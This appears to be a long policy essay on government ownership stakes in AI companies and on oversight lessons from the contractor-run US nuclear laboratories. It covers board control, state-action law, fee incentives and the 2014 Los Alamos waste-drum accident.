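If the government held a stake in an AI company on the same terms as its Intel stake, it would have no say over safety. It would have no director on the board and no special access to test results, and it would have to support management in nearly every vote. A 5% stake with ordinary voting rights would be only slightly better, because the government could ask questions at shareholder meetings but other shareholders could outvote it.

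Sanders's bill would give the state real influence. The commission would place as many directors on each board as its shares could elect. Sanders described this in his op-ed as equal representation, but the commission could win more than half the seats. Where directors win by getting the most votes, a commission casting half the possible votes as a block would beat the other shareholders whenever some of them abstained or disagreed. Its directors would have to pursue five goals, including public safety, and the bill would protect them from lawsuits when this hurt profits. Comsat's presidential directors had neither this voting strength nor this legal protection.

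But safety would have to compete with the other four goals: worker welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* says there would be a commissioner with AI safety expertise, but the bill itself requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI systems, so a former product manager could qualify. The directors would also depend on what managers chose to report, because the bill sets up no inspectors.

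Another clause in the bill, meant to prevent a cartel, could get in the way of safety. It forbids the commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate the competitive conduct of rival companies. If two laboratories were each about to release a model that had failed the same safety test, the commission's directors might want both to wait, since neither would willingly wait alone, but arranging that could break the law. Congress could fix this by exempting safety decisions from the ban. American Action Forum has the opposite worry, that directors with identical goals will coordinate anyway and nobody will be able to enforce the ban.

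A golden share could be more precise than an ordinary shareholding. Its terms might require government consent before a company releases a model's weights or sells itself to a foreign buyer. The veto would be useful only if officials learned of a plan in time and understood it. If the share followed the U.S. Steel model, one politician would hold the veto.

### Whether an owner regulates more gently

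A stake gives the state a reason to treat the company leniently. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, so the government would gain by helping it grow. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, adds that the state would have an incentive never to let such companies fail. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but Congress could find the money elsewhere.

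However, the government already collects 21% of a company's profit in tax if the company pays the full federal rate. If the government also owned 5% of the shares, its claim would rise to only about 25% of profit (21% plus 5% of the remaining 79%). At 50% ownership, it would be about 60%. The financial incentive alone should therefore change the government's behaviour only a little under OpenAI's reported offer, but a lot under Sanders's plan.

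Political incentives may matter more than revenue. Share prices are public every day, and a president can take credit for them. Trump said in his October interview that the Intel stake had made the country about $60 billion. A yearly payment to every household would give voters a financial interest as well. If a regulator's decision to delay a model cut everyone's cheque by $100, voters would complain to members of Congress.

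The Intel deal suggests, but only weakly, that a state becomes less demanding when it becomes an owner. Five days after the agreement, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August, the Commerce Department removed the project milestones from Intel's grant, along with most workforce conditions and a requirement to share some profits with the government. It kept restrictions on expanding in certain foreign countries and on spending the money on dividends or share buybacks. But the government negotiated its stake and the looser terms together, and Intel gave shares in return for the relief. The conditions also concerned the use of subsidies, not public safety.

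Better evidence comes from public utilities. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared publicly and privately owned facilities in the United States under clean air and drinking water laws. The public facilities broke the rules more often and were less likely to be penalized. These facilities were wholly public and usually belonged to a different level of government from the regulator, so the result may not hold for a federal minority stake. It still suggests that regulators find it harder to punish a public body than a private one, even when they earn no dividends from it.

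Supporters of public ownership could reply that private companies also make regulators more lenient by lobbying, and that a public owner could at least vote for caution. Both effects are plausible. The risk that public ownership makes regulators lenient is easier to manage if the people who hold the shares do not also write or enforce the safety rules.

### When a company becomes part of the government

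Government shareholdings also affect a company's legal status, though less than one might expect. Quimbee's *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* recounts the leading case, in which the artist Michael Lebron contracted to display a billboard advertisement in New York's Penn Station, subject to approval by Amtrak, the national passenger railway. His design attacked the Coors brewing family's support for right-wing causes. Amtrak rejected it as political, and Lebron sued under the First Amendment, which restrains the government but not private companies.

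Congress had declared in Amtrak's statute that it was not a government agency, in the same words that it had used for Comsat. In 1995 the Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that this did not settle the constitutional question. Justice Scalia's opinion laid down a test. A corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes if the government:

1. creates it by special law,
2. does so to further governmental objectives, and
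3. keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

Amtrak met all three conditions. The President directly appointed six of its nine directors. The ruling established only that the First Amendment applied to Amtrak. An appeals court later decided that Amtrak had lawfully refused the advertisement, because it had consistently kept political advertising off that billboard.

Comsat failed the third condition because the president appointed only three of its 15 directors. Intel and U.S. Steel fail the first and third, and OpenAI would too if it gave up 5% of its shares. Pham's proposed AGI consortium would have a federal charter but a private majority on its board, so it would probably also count as private. Even Sanders's bill might leave the companies private, because Congress would not have created them and the commission would have no guaranteed right to most of the board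 seats, although it could often win them.

A chartered AGI corporation would be subject to the First Amendment if the president had permanent authority to appoint most of its board. A company under temporary government control probably would not be, because Scalia distinguished Amtrak from Conrail, a freight railway whose government-appointed majority was due to end once it had repaid enough of its federal debt. A government that seized an AI company in an emergency might therefore control it for years without making it subject to the First Amendment.

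When the Court returned to Amtrak in *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), Justice Kennedy's opinion relied not only on the board but also on the government's ownership of most of the stock, its detailed supervision of the railway and more than $41 billion in subsidies over Amtrak's life. Share ownership can thus strengthen the case that a company is governmental, but the Court has never held that it is enough by itself.

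### What follows for an AI company

If a governmental AI company closed the accounts of users who criticised the president, those users could sue under the First Amendment. The company's employees would also have some protection for speaking out on public matters. It is less clear whether users could challenge what the model writes, since a court might treat its answers as the government's own speech, which the government may choose. Users of a private AI company have no First Amendment claim against it, and the company can use its own speech rights to resist government orders about what its models may write.

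**Records.** Scalia's opinion left Congress free to decide which ordinary statutes apply to a government-created company. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, covers government corporations and "government controlled" ones unless Congress provides otherwise. Congress applied the Act to Amtrak for any year in which the railway receives a federal subsidy. An AI company covered by the Act could still withhold classified material and trade secrets, so requesters would not obtain model weights, but they might obtain parts of incident reports. A private company need not answer requests, so the public could request only the documents that agencies hold about it.

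**Audit.** Congress passed the Government Corporation Control Act in 1945, after years in which agencies had set up corporations, some under state law, with little congressional supervision. The Act now requires wholly owned government corporations to send the President a yearly budget. Those corporations, and the mixed-ownership corporations the Act covers, must also be audited and report to Congress. But the Act covers only the corporations it lists, and Congress removed Amtrak from the list in 1997. A new AI corporation could therefore pass the *Lebron* test and still be exempt from these rules unless Congress added it. The Act also forbids an agency to create or acquire a corporation to act as an agency unless Congress specifically authorises it. That would probably stop a president from setting up a government AGI company by executive order. It is much less likely to stop the government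 from buying a passive stake, though Intel warned its investors that a court or Congress might find its own deal with the government unauthorised.

**Delegated power.** The 2015 case arose because Congress had told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to write performance standards together. Freight railways, which own most of the track that Amtrak uses, could face investigations and damages if they delayed its trains. They argued that Congress could not give such power to a private company. The Supreme Court held that Amtrak was governmental for this purpose and sent the case back. In 2016 the appeals court struck the scheme down again, ruling that a self-interested company, even a governmental one, should not regulate its competitors. In 2018 it allowed a version in which Amtrak could no longer force the agency into arbitration.

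The same problem would arise if Congress let a state-backed AI company write the safety tests that its rivals had to pass. If the company were private, the courts would probably let it propose tests but not impose them. If it were governmental, executives with that much authority might need formal appointment as federal officers, and the rivals could still object that a competitor was regulating them. Either way, the arrangement would be safer in court if an agency that built no models of its own made the final decision.

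## The operating contract at the US nuclear laboratories

The American government owns its nuclear laboratories, as it never owned Comsat, and pays for nearly all their work. But the staff and managers work for a contractor, so officials have to steer each laboratory through a long-term operating contract. Contractors run 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, work mainly on nuclear weapons and come under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a partly independent agency within the department. If the government moved AI researchers to a secure site under company management, as Aschenbrenner predicted, it would probably need a contract like this.

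### Operators who took no profit

In 1943 the Army contracted with the University of California to run Los Alamos. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *GOCO Heritage*, this arrangement, in which the government owns a laboratory and a contractor runs it, was new, and the government later copied it many times. The Army had first planned to put the scientists in uniform, but several physicists it needed refused to come on those terms. Under the university they remained civilians, and the project could hire them without going through the civil service.

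Six years later President Truman asked AT&T to take over Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons. AT&T ran the laboratory for no profit and no fee until 1993. It may have agreed partly because the Justice Department had sued in January 1949 to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its manufacturing arm, which took on Sandia.

An operator without a fee has fewer reasons to cut corners. In the earlier example of the worn valve, a no-fee operator would lose no fee by stopping the plutonium plant for repairs. But it would still have a reputation to protect, and might prefer that officials never heard about the valve.

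### One year under the contract

The guiding rule is that the government decides what a laboratory should do and the contractor decides how. A year runs roughly as follows:

1. Congress appropriates the money. The department sets the programme of work and writes an evaluation plan, with goals for research, leadership and site management.
2. The contractor chooses the methods, hires the staff, buys the equipment and manages the subcontractors.
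3. A federal field office at the site observes the work, reads the contractor's reports and approves some of its decisions.
4. At the end of the year, federal officials grade the contractor against the plan, and the grade affects its fee.
5. As the contract nears the end of its term, the department extends it or opens it to competition.

The line between "what" and "how" blurs in practice because officials need the laboratory's advice to know what is possible. Los Alamos, for example, is setting up production of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. The National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020) found that NNSA had given the laboratory clear latitude over how to make the pits, and that the laboratory's expertise was also influencing the programme itself.

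Field offices have considerable discretion. In Physics Today's *Can a trusting relationship between DOE and its labs be restored?* (2017), Kimberly Budil of the University of California said the contracting officer at a site often prevails over headquarters. The rules on hiring and paying top managers therefore varied widely between laboratories.

The yearly grade puts fairly little money at stake. A commission that Congress created to review the national laboratories calculated that the available fee averaged 1.76% of a laboratory's budget from the department, or $17.6 million on a budget of $1 billion (Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues, 2015). The operator has more to lose when the contract comes up for renewal, because it could lose the whole contract to a rival. But the department's evaluations for 2016 contained too little about costs to help officials decide whether to extend a contract,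 according to a 2019 Government Accountability Office study cited by the Congressional Research Service.

Competition for the contract also has drawbacks. When a group led by Honeywell replaced Lockheed Martin at Sandia in 2017, most of the staff stayed, but all the top managers and many middle managers left. The new contract ran for five years and could be extended a year at a time to a maximum of ten, although the laboratory has to plan its research decades ahead. The threat of replacement is the government's strongest leverage over an operator, but if officials carry it out, they lose many of the managers who know the work best.

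### Privileged access and the ban on competing

All 16 contractor-run laboratories are FFRDCs, and the terms of that status (privileged access, independence and the ban on competing) depend on one another. Suppose a laboratory tests batteries from two rival companies. Neither company would share its data if the laboratory could use the data to bid against it, and neither would trust the results if the laboratory had a stake in its rival. The ban does not bind the laboratory's parent organisation, so someone also has to keep the data from the parent's sales staff. A laboratory that tested unreleased AI models would need the same protections.

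The laboratory is also partly shielded from competition. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal law lets agencies award contracts to FFRDCs without the open bidding they must normally use. A laboratory may also work for agencies other than its sponsor if no private firm has the necessary capabilities. In 1997 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called the lack of competition for much of this work unjustified. A trade association of government contractors has argued that private firms now do systems engineering at least as well as FFRDCs, though its members would gain from getting the work. The argument is weaker for research laboratories, which have test facilities that private firms lack. If a laboratory's mission is vague, officials will struggle to decide which tasks belong to it, much as Comsat's loosely worded charter made it hard to tell which ventures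 the company could pursue.

### From trust to checklists

The National Academies trace the decline of this arrangement to the early 1990s, when investigators were examining whether the department's laboratories complied with environmental, health, safety, security and contracting laws. The end of the Cold War had also left people unsure what the weapons laboratories were for. Managers began to put compliance ahead of the mission and to avoid risks instead of weighing them, and morale fell.

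Rules accumulated because the department often responded to an accident or security lapse at one site by writing requirements for all of them, and was much slower to remove rules. In 2015, according to Glauthier and colleagues, 87 departmental orders contained requirements for contractors, and 60 of them had gone more than four years without their scheduled renewal review. Some dated back to 1992. Officials had considered letting old orders expire automatically, but worried about losing long-standing safety rules. Their caution is understandable, since an official who cancels a rule may be blamed for the next accident, while the laboratory bears the burden of complying if the rule stays.

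The contracts grew accordingly. William Madia, who oversaw the SLAC accelerator laboratory for Stanford University, told Physics Today that an operating contract might have had 30 pages in the 1980s but could now run to 600 or more. SLAC's contract had three clauses about buying American goods and two conflicting clauses about fees. "With that many pages, everybody can find a way out," he said. In 2015, the Los Alamos contract included 97 Department of Energy directives, and SLAC's included 41 even though SLAC does no weapons work. At least five layers of the department, from the field office to the auditors at headquarters, monitored each laboratory.

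Most individual rules impose only a small burden. To meet one set of fire protection requirements, the Thomas Jefferson accelerator laboratory paid a consultant $75,000, used two weeks of staff time and then needed one permanent employee. Sandia's staff spent about 150 hours on a proposed change to its personnel rules that NNSA eventually dropped. But in the first half of 2015 alone, NNSA asked to add or change about 70 clauses and directives in Sandia's contract. Glauthier and colleagues found that the department did not add up the cost of such changes or allow for it in the laboratories' funding.

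### The reviews of 2014, 2015 and 2020

In 2014 a panel appointed by Congress examined how the government ran its nuclear weapons laboratories and plants. Its chairmen were Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral. Both testified two years later, in statements titled *Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*. Augustine (2016) repeated the panel's finding of "dysfunctional relationships" between the government and the operators. Mies (2016) said that over two decades the old trust had given way to an arm's-length and sometimes adversarial relationship.

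The panel wanted the government to pay operators a fixed fee and to reward good work mainly with longer contracts. It also called for fewer audits and for replacing some departmental rules with accepted industry standards. Mies admitted that little of this was new, since many of about 50 earlier studies had reached similar findings.

Glauthier and colleagues reached much the same diagnosis a year later and called it "broken trust", but they did not find it at every laboratory. Brookhaven and Pacific Northwest, which do mostly civilian science, got on much better with the department than they had ten years before. Their commission proposed that each laboratory agree a plan of fewer than ten pages with the department every year and then be free to carry it out. If a laboratory did badly, the department could take away some of its authority or release its money in smaller stages, without putting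 new rules on the others.

The two reviews were less independent than they look, because Augustine and T.J. Glauthier, the commission's co-chairman, served on both. Another member of the 2014 panel, Michael Anastasio, had directed both Livermore and Los Alamos, and Lockheed Martin was managing Sandia when the panel reported. The reviewers may well have been right, but people who have run laboratories are likely to see the burden of a rule more clearly than the accidents it prevents.

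Neither review proposed abandoning contractors. A 1995 task force had gone further and recommended putting the laboratories under a government-owned corporation. Energy department officials replied in *Fixing the National Laboratory System*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the reform proposals of the time either addressed the wrong problems or were unlikely to succeed. The 2015 commission even suggested that the department consider hiring a contractor for the one laboratory it ran itself, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, because its research was less consistent than the research at the best contractor-run laboratories. That comparison doesn't prove much about contractors, since only about 10% of the laboratory's money paid for its own research and its director also had to oversee a large contracting office.

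By 2020 relations had improved enough that the National Academies, which spent several years following the reforms at NNSA, concluded that "dysfunctional" no longer described them, particularly among senior managers. Lower down, responsibilities were still unclear, and some scientists could not tell whose approval they needed for particular tasks. Senior NNSA officials also disagreed about whether the laboratories were trusted advisers or much like any other contractor.

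The National Academies also cited a 2019 government survey that listed 91 burdensome requirements. Security accounted for 33 of them, safety for 14 and personnel for 10. The department or NNSA had imposed 72% of the requirements, so they could have changed most of them without asking Congress. NNSA promised to review 16 of them that year.

The survey should be read with care, because the operators helped compile the list and a burdensome requirement can still be worth having. The laboratories' own managers were also responsible for some of the paperwork. A few senior scientists estimated that they spent up to a fifth of their time on tasks that assistants could have done, because the laboratories had cut support staff to reduce overheads.

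### Checking transactions and checking results

Most of the reformers wanted the department to do less transactional oversight, in which officials inspect or approve individual actions, and instead judge operators by their results and by whether their own controls work. In emergency planning, for example, a 93-page departmental order from 2016 specified which responders needed training, how often they had to repeat it and how many exercises a site had to hold each year. An inspector can check all of that from the records. To check results, the inspector would have to stage an emergency without warning and see whether the responders coped.

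NNSA's plant in Kansas City, which makes non-nuclear parts for weapons, has gone furthest in this direction. For more than a decade before 2020, the plant used national, state and industry standards for much of its health, safety and environmental work, while other sites had to follow the department's own rules. Because many companies use these outside standards, the plant can hire people who already know them, and inspectors can compare it with ordinary factories. The National Academies thought the approach had apparently succeeded, but NNSA had not adopted it at any other site.

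Kansas City is an easy place to try outside standards because it does not handle plutonium or weapons uranium. The 2015 commission recommended them only for work that was neither nuclear nor highly hazardous. But even a dangerous laboratory does plenty of ordinary work, and a rule written for a plutonium building may make little sense in an office.

An operator's methods do not always transfer between sites either. The National Academies described a manufacturing company whose methods worked very well at a production plant but much less well at a laboratory it also managed. They did not name the company, but the description fits Honeywell, which ran both the Kansas City plant and the Sandia laboratory. A company that runs data centres well might likewise manage AI research poorly.

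The department tried a similar reform at one of its laboratories, SLAC. A team from Stanford, SLAC and the department spent ten months reviewing 223 departmental orders line by line, and a new contract took effect in October 2016. Stanford's policies replaced the department's on purchasing, personnel and computer security. The team kept the department's order on running accelerators because Stanford had nothing equivalent. Physics Today reported that Stanford, which had often waited weeks or months for permission, could now approve contracts of up to $25 million itself, and that officials would audit them afterwards. The department had planned to use the contract as a model for other laboratories, but its staff resisted.

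### Whether heavy oversight made the sites safer

Critics of detailed checking point out that serious failures happened while it was in force. In 2012 a nun and two other protesters broke into a protected area of the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee. In February 2014 a drum of radioactive waste burst inside an underground repository in New Mexico. Augustine, who had reviewed the break-in for the energy secretary, saw similar causes in both cases, with responsibility spread across so many organisations that no one was clearly accountable.

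These failures show that heavy oversight does not guarantee safety, but not that lighter oversight would have done better, because nobody can count the accidents that the rules prevented. Comparing laboratories would not settle the question, because the department puts the most rules on the most hazardous sites, and Los Alamos would probably have more serious accidents than SLAC under any contract. Comparing decades would not settle it either, because the rules multiplied just as the country stopped making new warheads, which would have reduced the danger anyway.

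The record on large construction projects is easier to judge, because cost and delay can be measured. The department's Office of Science, which oversees ten laboratories, has experts from outside a project review it frequently while it is under way. According to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2026), these peer reviews helped the office catch problems before they affected cost or schedule, and in 2009 GAO took the office off its list of high-risk federal programmes.

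NNSA has stayed on that list. Its own investigation of a much-delayed uranium plant at Y-12 found that it had learned late about the rising cost partly because it oversaw the contractor poorly and had unreliable data. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) reported that cost overruns on NNSA's major projects had grown from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025, and the combined delays from 9 years to 30. Nuclear buildings are harder to build than most scientific facilities, which explains part of the gap. But the hundreds of pages of requirements that NNSA's operators had to follow did not give officials early warning of the overruns. Regular visits by people who understood the work seem to have served the Office of Science better.

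### The loosening of 2025 and 2026

The department has recently given its operators more freedom. In March 2025 the energy secretary ordered changes to the rules for construction projects and large equipment. The changes let officials delegate approval of projects costing up to $300 million and required fewer independent reviews for those costing between $300 million and $1 billion. Of the 80 projects under way at contractor-run sites in January 2026, 41 cost $300 million or less.

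The Office of Science let laboratory directors decide whether 20 projects at nine laboratories could move from one stage to the next, for example from design to construction. The directors work for the contractors, so a contractor's employee now makes a decision that a senior federal official used to make. NNSA refused to do the same. Its lawyers advised that the role was inherently governmental, meaning that only federal officials could perform it. Two parts of the same department therefore drew the line between "what" and "how" in different places. A state-backed AI project would face the same question in deciding who could approve a very large training run.

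Office of Science officials made a reasonable case to GAO that a second federal approval duplicated work, since the directors were already reviewing the same documents. The office can take back the approval power if a project runs into trouble, and it kept control of eight other projects for reasons that included nuclear hazards and staff shortages. GAO was more worried that the secretary's plan would make independent peer reviews optional, although they had served the Office of Science well. Neither the department nor NNSA had set any measure of whether the changes were working, though both agreed to do so.

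In August 2026 the Department of Energy turned to the laboratories' rules for daily operations. In *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), it cited three decades of outside recommendations and promised to keep strong protections for workers and the public. The department revised or cancelled about 58 directives in the first phase, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026), and 34 of them were in the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory's operating contract.

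With fewer rules, officials depend more on what the operators report about themselves. Since 2002 the department has been moving towards contractor assurance systems, in which an operator looks for its own faults, ranks them by seriousness, fixes them and tells the government. GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026), published two weeks after the August announcement, examined how well these systems worked for three contractors cleaning up old nuclear sites. The cleanup contracts are separate from the laboratories' operating contracts, but they use the same kind of system.

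Federal field offices rated the systems at Hanford, in Washington state, and at Idaho as effective without saying what "effective" meant. Workers at Idaho then had 15 incidents in eight months that put them at risk of excessive radiation exposure. When the Hanford contractor checked 33 of its most serious problems, it found that it had improperly closed 13. A review at Los Alamos found that managers pressed staff to classify problems as minor. In 2024 the department's inspectors judged that contractors had mishandled a quarter of about 4,000 problems across nine sites, and that four contractors had classified hundreds of failures to meet nuclear safety requirements as optional improvements.

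Headquarters knew little of this. It had not done its planned assessments of the field offices since 2020, and it had not heard about the 15 incidents at Idaho. It tracked 64 problems across all the cleanup sites in 2024 and 2025, while one contractor at Hanford recorded 4,642 over roughly the same period. GAO recommended that the department define an effective system, with measurable criteria, and the department agreed. The department had accepted similar advice from an outside safety board after a 2022 review, but in January 2026 headquarters officials knew of no concrete steps to follow it.

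## Fees, liability and the loss of a contract

If officials depend on an operator's own reports, they need to give the operator reasons to run the site safely and admit its mistakes. At Los Alamos, the government tried to do this with money. In 2006 it replaced a university that earned a small fee with a consortium that could earn several times as much, and in 2018 it replaced the consortium with a group led by nonprofits.

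### Three operators and their fees

The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from 1943 and, near the end, could earn at most $8.7 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Next Los Alamos Lab Manager to Get Hefty Pay Hike* (2005). After a series of management, safety and security problems, including a long shutdown in 2004, the Department of Energy opened the contract to competition for the first time and offered the winner up to $79 million a year.

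Tyler Przybylek, the new contract's chief author, explained the theory behind it in Physics Today's *What went wrong with the Los Alamos contract?* (2016). He expected the university's scientists to keep working as they had for 60 years, and the industrial partners, who wanted the fee and had reputations to protect, to insist that the work be done properly. The university joined Bechtel and two other companies to form Los Alamos National Security, which won the contract and took over in June 2006.

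Triad, the current operator, began work in November 2018. According to ExchangeMonitor, its leaders are all nonprofits: the University of California, Texas A&M University and the research institute Battelle. The government first proposed to cap the new operator's fee at $30 million a year, but raised the cap to $50 million after companies objected.

| Operator | Period | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| University of California | 1943–2006 | At most $8.7 million a year near the end |
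| Los Alamos National Security (for profit) | 2006–2018 | $63.5 million in 2008; $6.25 million in 2014 |
| Triad (led by nonprofits) | Since 2018 | $33.1 million in its first contract year; $47.2 million in 2024 |

In 2024 prices, the university's maximum fee was worth about $14 million and the consortium's 2008 fee about $93 million. Triad earns roughly half of what the consortium did in a good year, but more than three times what the university could. A nonprofit cannot pay its fee out to shareholders, but it still has a reason to want the money because it can spend it on research or buildings.

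The operators also differ in how much of the fee they can lose. NNSA pays a fixed fee and an award fee, which depends on the operator's yearly grade. In 2008, 70% of the consortium's possible fee was at risk (NNSA, 2008), compared with 56% for Triad. NNSA's *Modification No. P00194* (2024), an amendment to Triad's contract, sets the fixed fee at 1% of the laboratory's estimated cost and the maximum award fee at about 1.3%.

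An ordinary bad mark costs a contractor very little. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) allotted $10 million of Triad's award fee to its nuclear weapons work and $4.3 million to "mission enablement", which includes waste, environmental compliance and safety documents for nuclear buildings. Triad scored 85% for mission enablement, which cost it about $640,000. NNSA also recorded equipment malfunctions and violations of operating rules at the plutonium facility, but counted them under weapons work, for which it still paid 90% of the fee.

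### The 2014 waste-drum accident

In January 2012 the Department of Energy agreed with New Mexico to move 3,706 cubic metres of plutonium-contaminated clothing, tools, soil and other waste out of Los Alamos by June 2014. The waste was going to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository near Carlsbad, in the south of the state. Some of the drums contained nitrate salts, which are oxidisers and can react violently with organic material. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Remediation of Selected Transuranic Waste Drums at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2014) traces how the laboratory mixed the two:

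1. In 2012 the laboratory stopped using an organic polymer to soak up liquid in these drums. An official on a team that advised on difficult waste told the inspectors that the reason was the danger of mixing organic material with nitrates.
2. In May 2012 the team recommended a safe absorbent: kitty litter made of clay or a similar mineral.
3. In August the laboratory rewrote its procedure to require "organic" kitty litter. The man who wrote it said that nobody had given him the team's paper, and he had relied on handwritten notes.
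4. Specialists in industrial hygiene, quality, engineering and radiation reviewed the procedure, but the laboratory did not ask anyone to check it for chemical reactions. The project that certified waste for the repository received a copy in September and raised no concerns.
5. A year later, the consortium and its subcontractor EnergySolutions began adding a liquid neutraliser. One of its ingredients reacted strongly with oxidisers, and again nobody had reviewed the chemistry.
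6. Late on 14 February 2014, a Los Alamos drum burst in the repository. Plutonium and americium escaped, and 21 workers received low doses of radiation.

The inspectors wrote before the department had determined the cause. *$73M in WIPP leak fines to pay for roadwork, other projects* (Malone, 2015) reported that federal investigators later confirmed that the litter and the neutraliser were incompatible with the waste. By then 508 of the 713 drums containing nitrate salts were already at the repository. The repository, the country's only permanent disposal site for this kind of waste, closed for nearly three years. It had received as many as 36 shipments a week before the accident and still had not returned to that rate in 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP shipment rates gradually rebounding, GAO finds* (2025).

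Nobody in this sequence seems to have knowingly accepted the danger to earn a fee. The deadline may have discouraged people from stopping to check, though the inspectors did not find that it had. A fee can give managers a reason to hire chemists and insist on proper reviews, but it does not directly affect an engineer who does not know that anything is wrong.

### How much of the loss the operator bore

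NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Evaluation Report* (2014) rated the consortium "Very Good" for its weapons work and "Unsatisfactory" for operations. According to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *LANL Performance Takes Hit From WIPP Incident*, the laboratory's director told employees that the operations score was zero. The consortium received $6.25 million of a possible $63.4 million.

Physics Today gives different figures for the same year: a fixed fee of $23.4 million and $18.2 million of a possible $40 million award. The fixed fee and the maximum award add up to $63.4 million, so these may be the amounts before a final deduction. The director's memo and news reports from the time all give $6.25 million.

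The consortium received about $57 million less than the full fee, but it would probably not have earned the full fee anyway. At its 2008 rate of 87%, it would have received about $55 million, so the accident cost it roughly $49 million. The company that ran the repository also received only $21,576 of the $8.1 million in incentives it could have earned that year.

The cost of the accident is harder to establish. In September 2014 the department expected to spend about $242 million on a first restart and up to $551 million on full operations, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Full Scale WIPP Operations May Not Resume Until 2019* (2014). By 2016 the direct clean-up estimate was $640 million, a campaign group reported in WISE International's *WIPP waste fiasco could cost US$2 billion*. The Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* gave an early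 estimate of nearly $1 billion, including delays at other sites. A later analysis by the same newspaper, reprinted as Government Technology's *2014 Nuclear Accident in New Mexico Ranks Among Costliest in US History*, found that the long-term total could exceed $2 billion.

The widest estimates include costs that are hard to assign. The repository's new ventilation system and shaft cost about $770 million, according to ExchangeMonitor's *New WIPP ventilation system, utility shaft ended up costing about $770M* (2026). But GAO reported that the department had traced earlier overruns on the ventilation system mainly to an inexperienced contractor and staffing problems. An ageing repository might also have needed some of this work anyway.

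NNSA also revoked a one-year extension of the consortium's contract and refused another for 2014. If each year would have brought $50 million in fees, the accident cost the consortium about $157 million altogether.

| Operator's loss | Share of a $640 million accident | Share of a $1 billion accident | Share of a $2 billion accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 fee only ($57 million) | 9% | 6% | 3% |
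| 2014 fee and two contract years ($157 million) | 25% | 16% | 8% |

In the earlier worn-valve example, the operator would stop the plant for repairs only if it bore more than 40% of the damage, and all of these shares are well below that.

Losing the contract was a bigger loss. The consortium could have run Los Alamos until 2026 if it had kept earning extensions. It needed 51 points out of 100 for operations in its 2015 evaluation and scored 49, which ended that possibility. At $50 million a year, the eight years between Triad's arrival and 2026 would have been worth about $400 million. The drum was only part of the reason, though. The consortium had already failed to earn an extension for 2013, and in May 2015 an electrical accident injured nine of the laboratory's workers.

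The partners did not suffer equally either. The University of California stayed at Los Alamos as part of Triad, while Bechtel lost its place there. But a government with few qualified operators to choose from cannot exclude one for long, and Bechtel now leads the company that runs the repository.

Critics disagreed about whether even the fee cut was fair. Jay Coghlan of the watchdog group Nuclear Watch New Mexico welcomed the cut and called its size "astounding". James Conca, a specialist in nuclear waste, told the Los Angeles Times that one person had made a terrible mistake and that taking the laboratory's profit "doesn't fix anything". The inspectors found that several groups of reviewers had missed the error, which counts against blaming one person. But Conca was right that penalizing the owners does little by itself to repair a review process.

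### Who paid New Mexico

In December 2014 the state demanded $54.3 million in civil penalties, $36.6 million of it for violations at Los Alamos and the rest for violations at the repository. The final settlement, in January 2016, replaced the penalties with about $74 million of projects. Accounts differ on who paid. Physics Today reported that NNSA and the Los Alamos consortium had agreed to pay. Malone wrote that federal taxpayers would pay and that the deal spared the contractors. New Mexico's environment secretary, Ryan Flynn, said in the Albuquerque Journal's *Settlement over WIPP and LANL violations finalized* (2016) that a large portion came from the fee withheld from the consortium.

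The settlement documents mostly support Malone. The *General Principles of Agreement* (2015) between the New Mexico Environment Department and the Department of Energy (DOE) settled the claims against both contractors but made DOE responsible for funding every project. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Settlement Agreement and Stipulated Final Order* (2016) for the repository required DOE to pay $34 million for roads. It made DOE and the repository's contractor jointly responsible for another $5 million to train emergency responders and build an emergency centre. DOE had already built the centre before the settlement became final.

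Flynn's account is compatible with this. When NNSA cut the consortium's fee, the government kept the money and could spend it on roads. The consortium had already lost that money and would have lost it even without a settlement, so adding the $74 million to its losses would count the same dollars twice.

Much of the spending also benefited the department. It included $46 million for roads used by waste trucks and $10 million for water pipes at Los Alamos. Greg Mello of the Los Alamos Study Group, a watchdog group, argued that the department should have been doing this maintenance anyway. The state got more than it had first demanded, but the settlement put hardly any extra pressure on the operators.

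### Indemnity and civil penalties

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 protects operators from much larger losses. Under the Act, the Department of Energy promises to cover its contractors' liability to the public for a nuclear accident. In 2005, Congress capped this coverage at $10 billion, adjusted for inflation. The indemnity applies even if the contractor was grossly negligent. In 2016, two former operators of the Rocky Flats plutonium plant agreed to a $375 million settlement with its neighbours, and the government covered the cost. The indemnity also protects accident victims, who could recover little from a bankrupt company.

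The indemnity mattered less in the 2014 accident, because most of the damage was to the government's own repository and clean-up programme. The government paid for repairs as the owner, and under its contracts it reimbursed the companies that carried them out. Even if Congress abolished the indemnity, an operator would therefore still have little to lose from this kind of accident.

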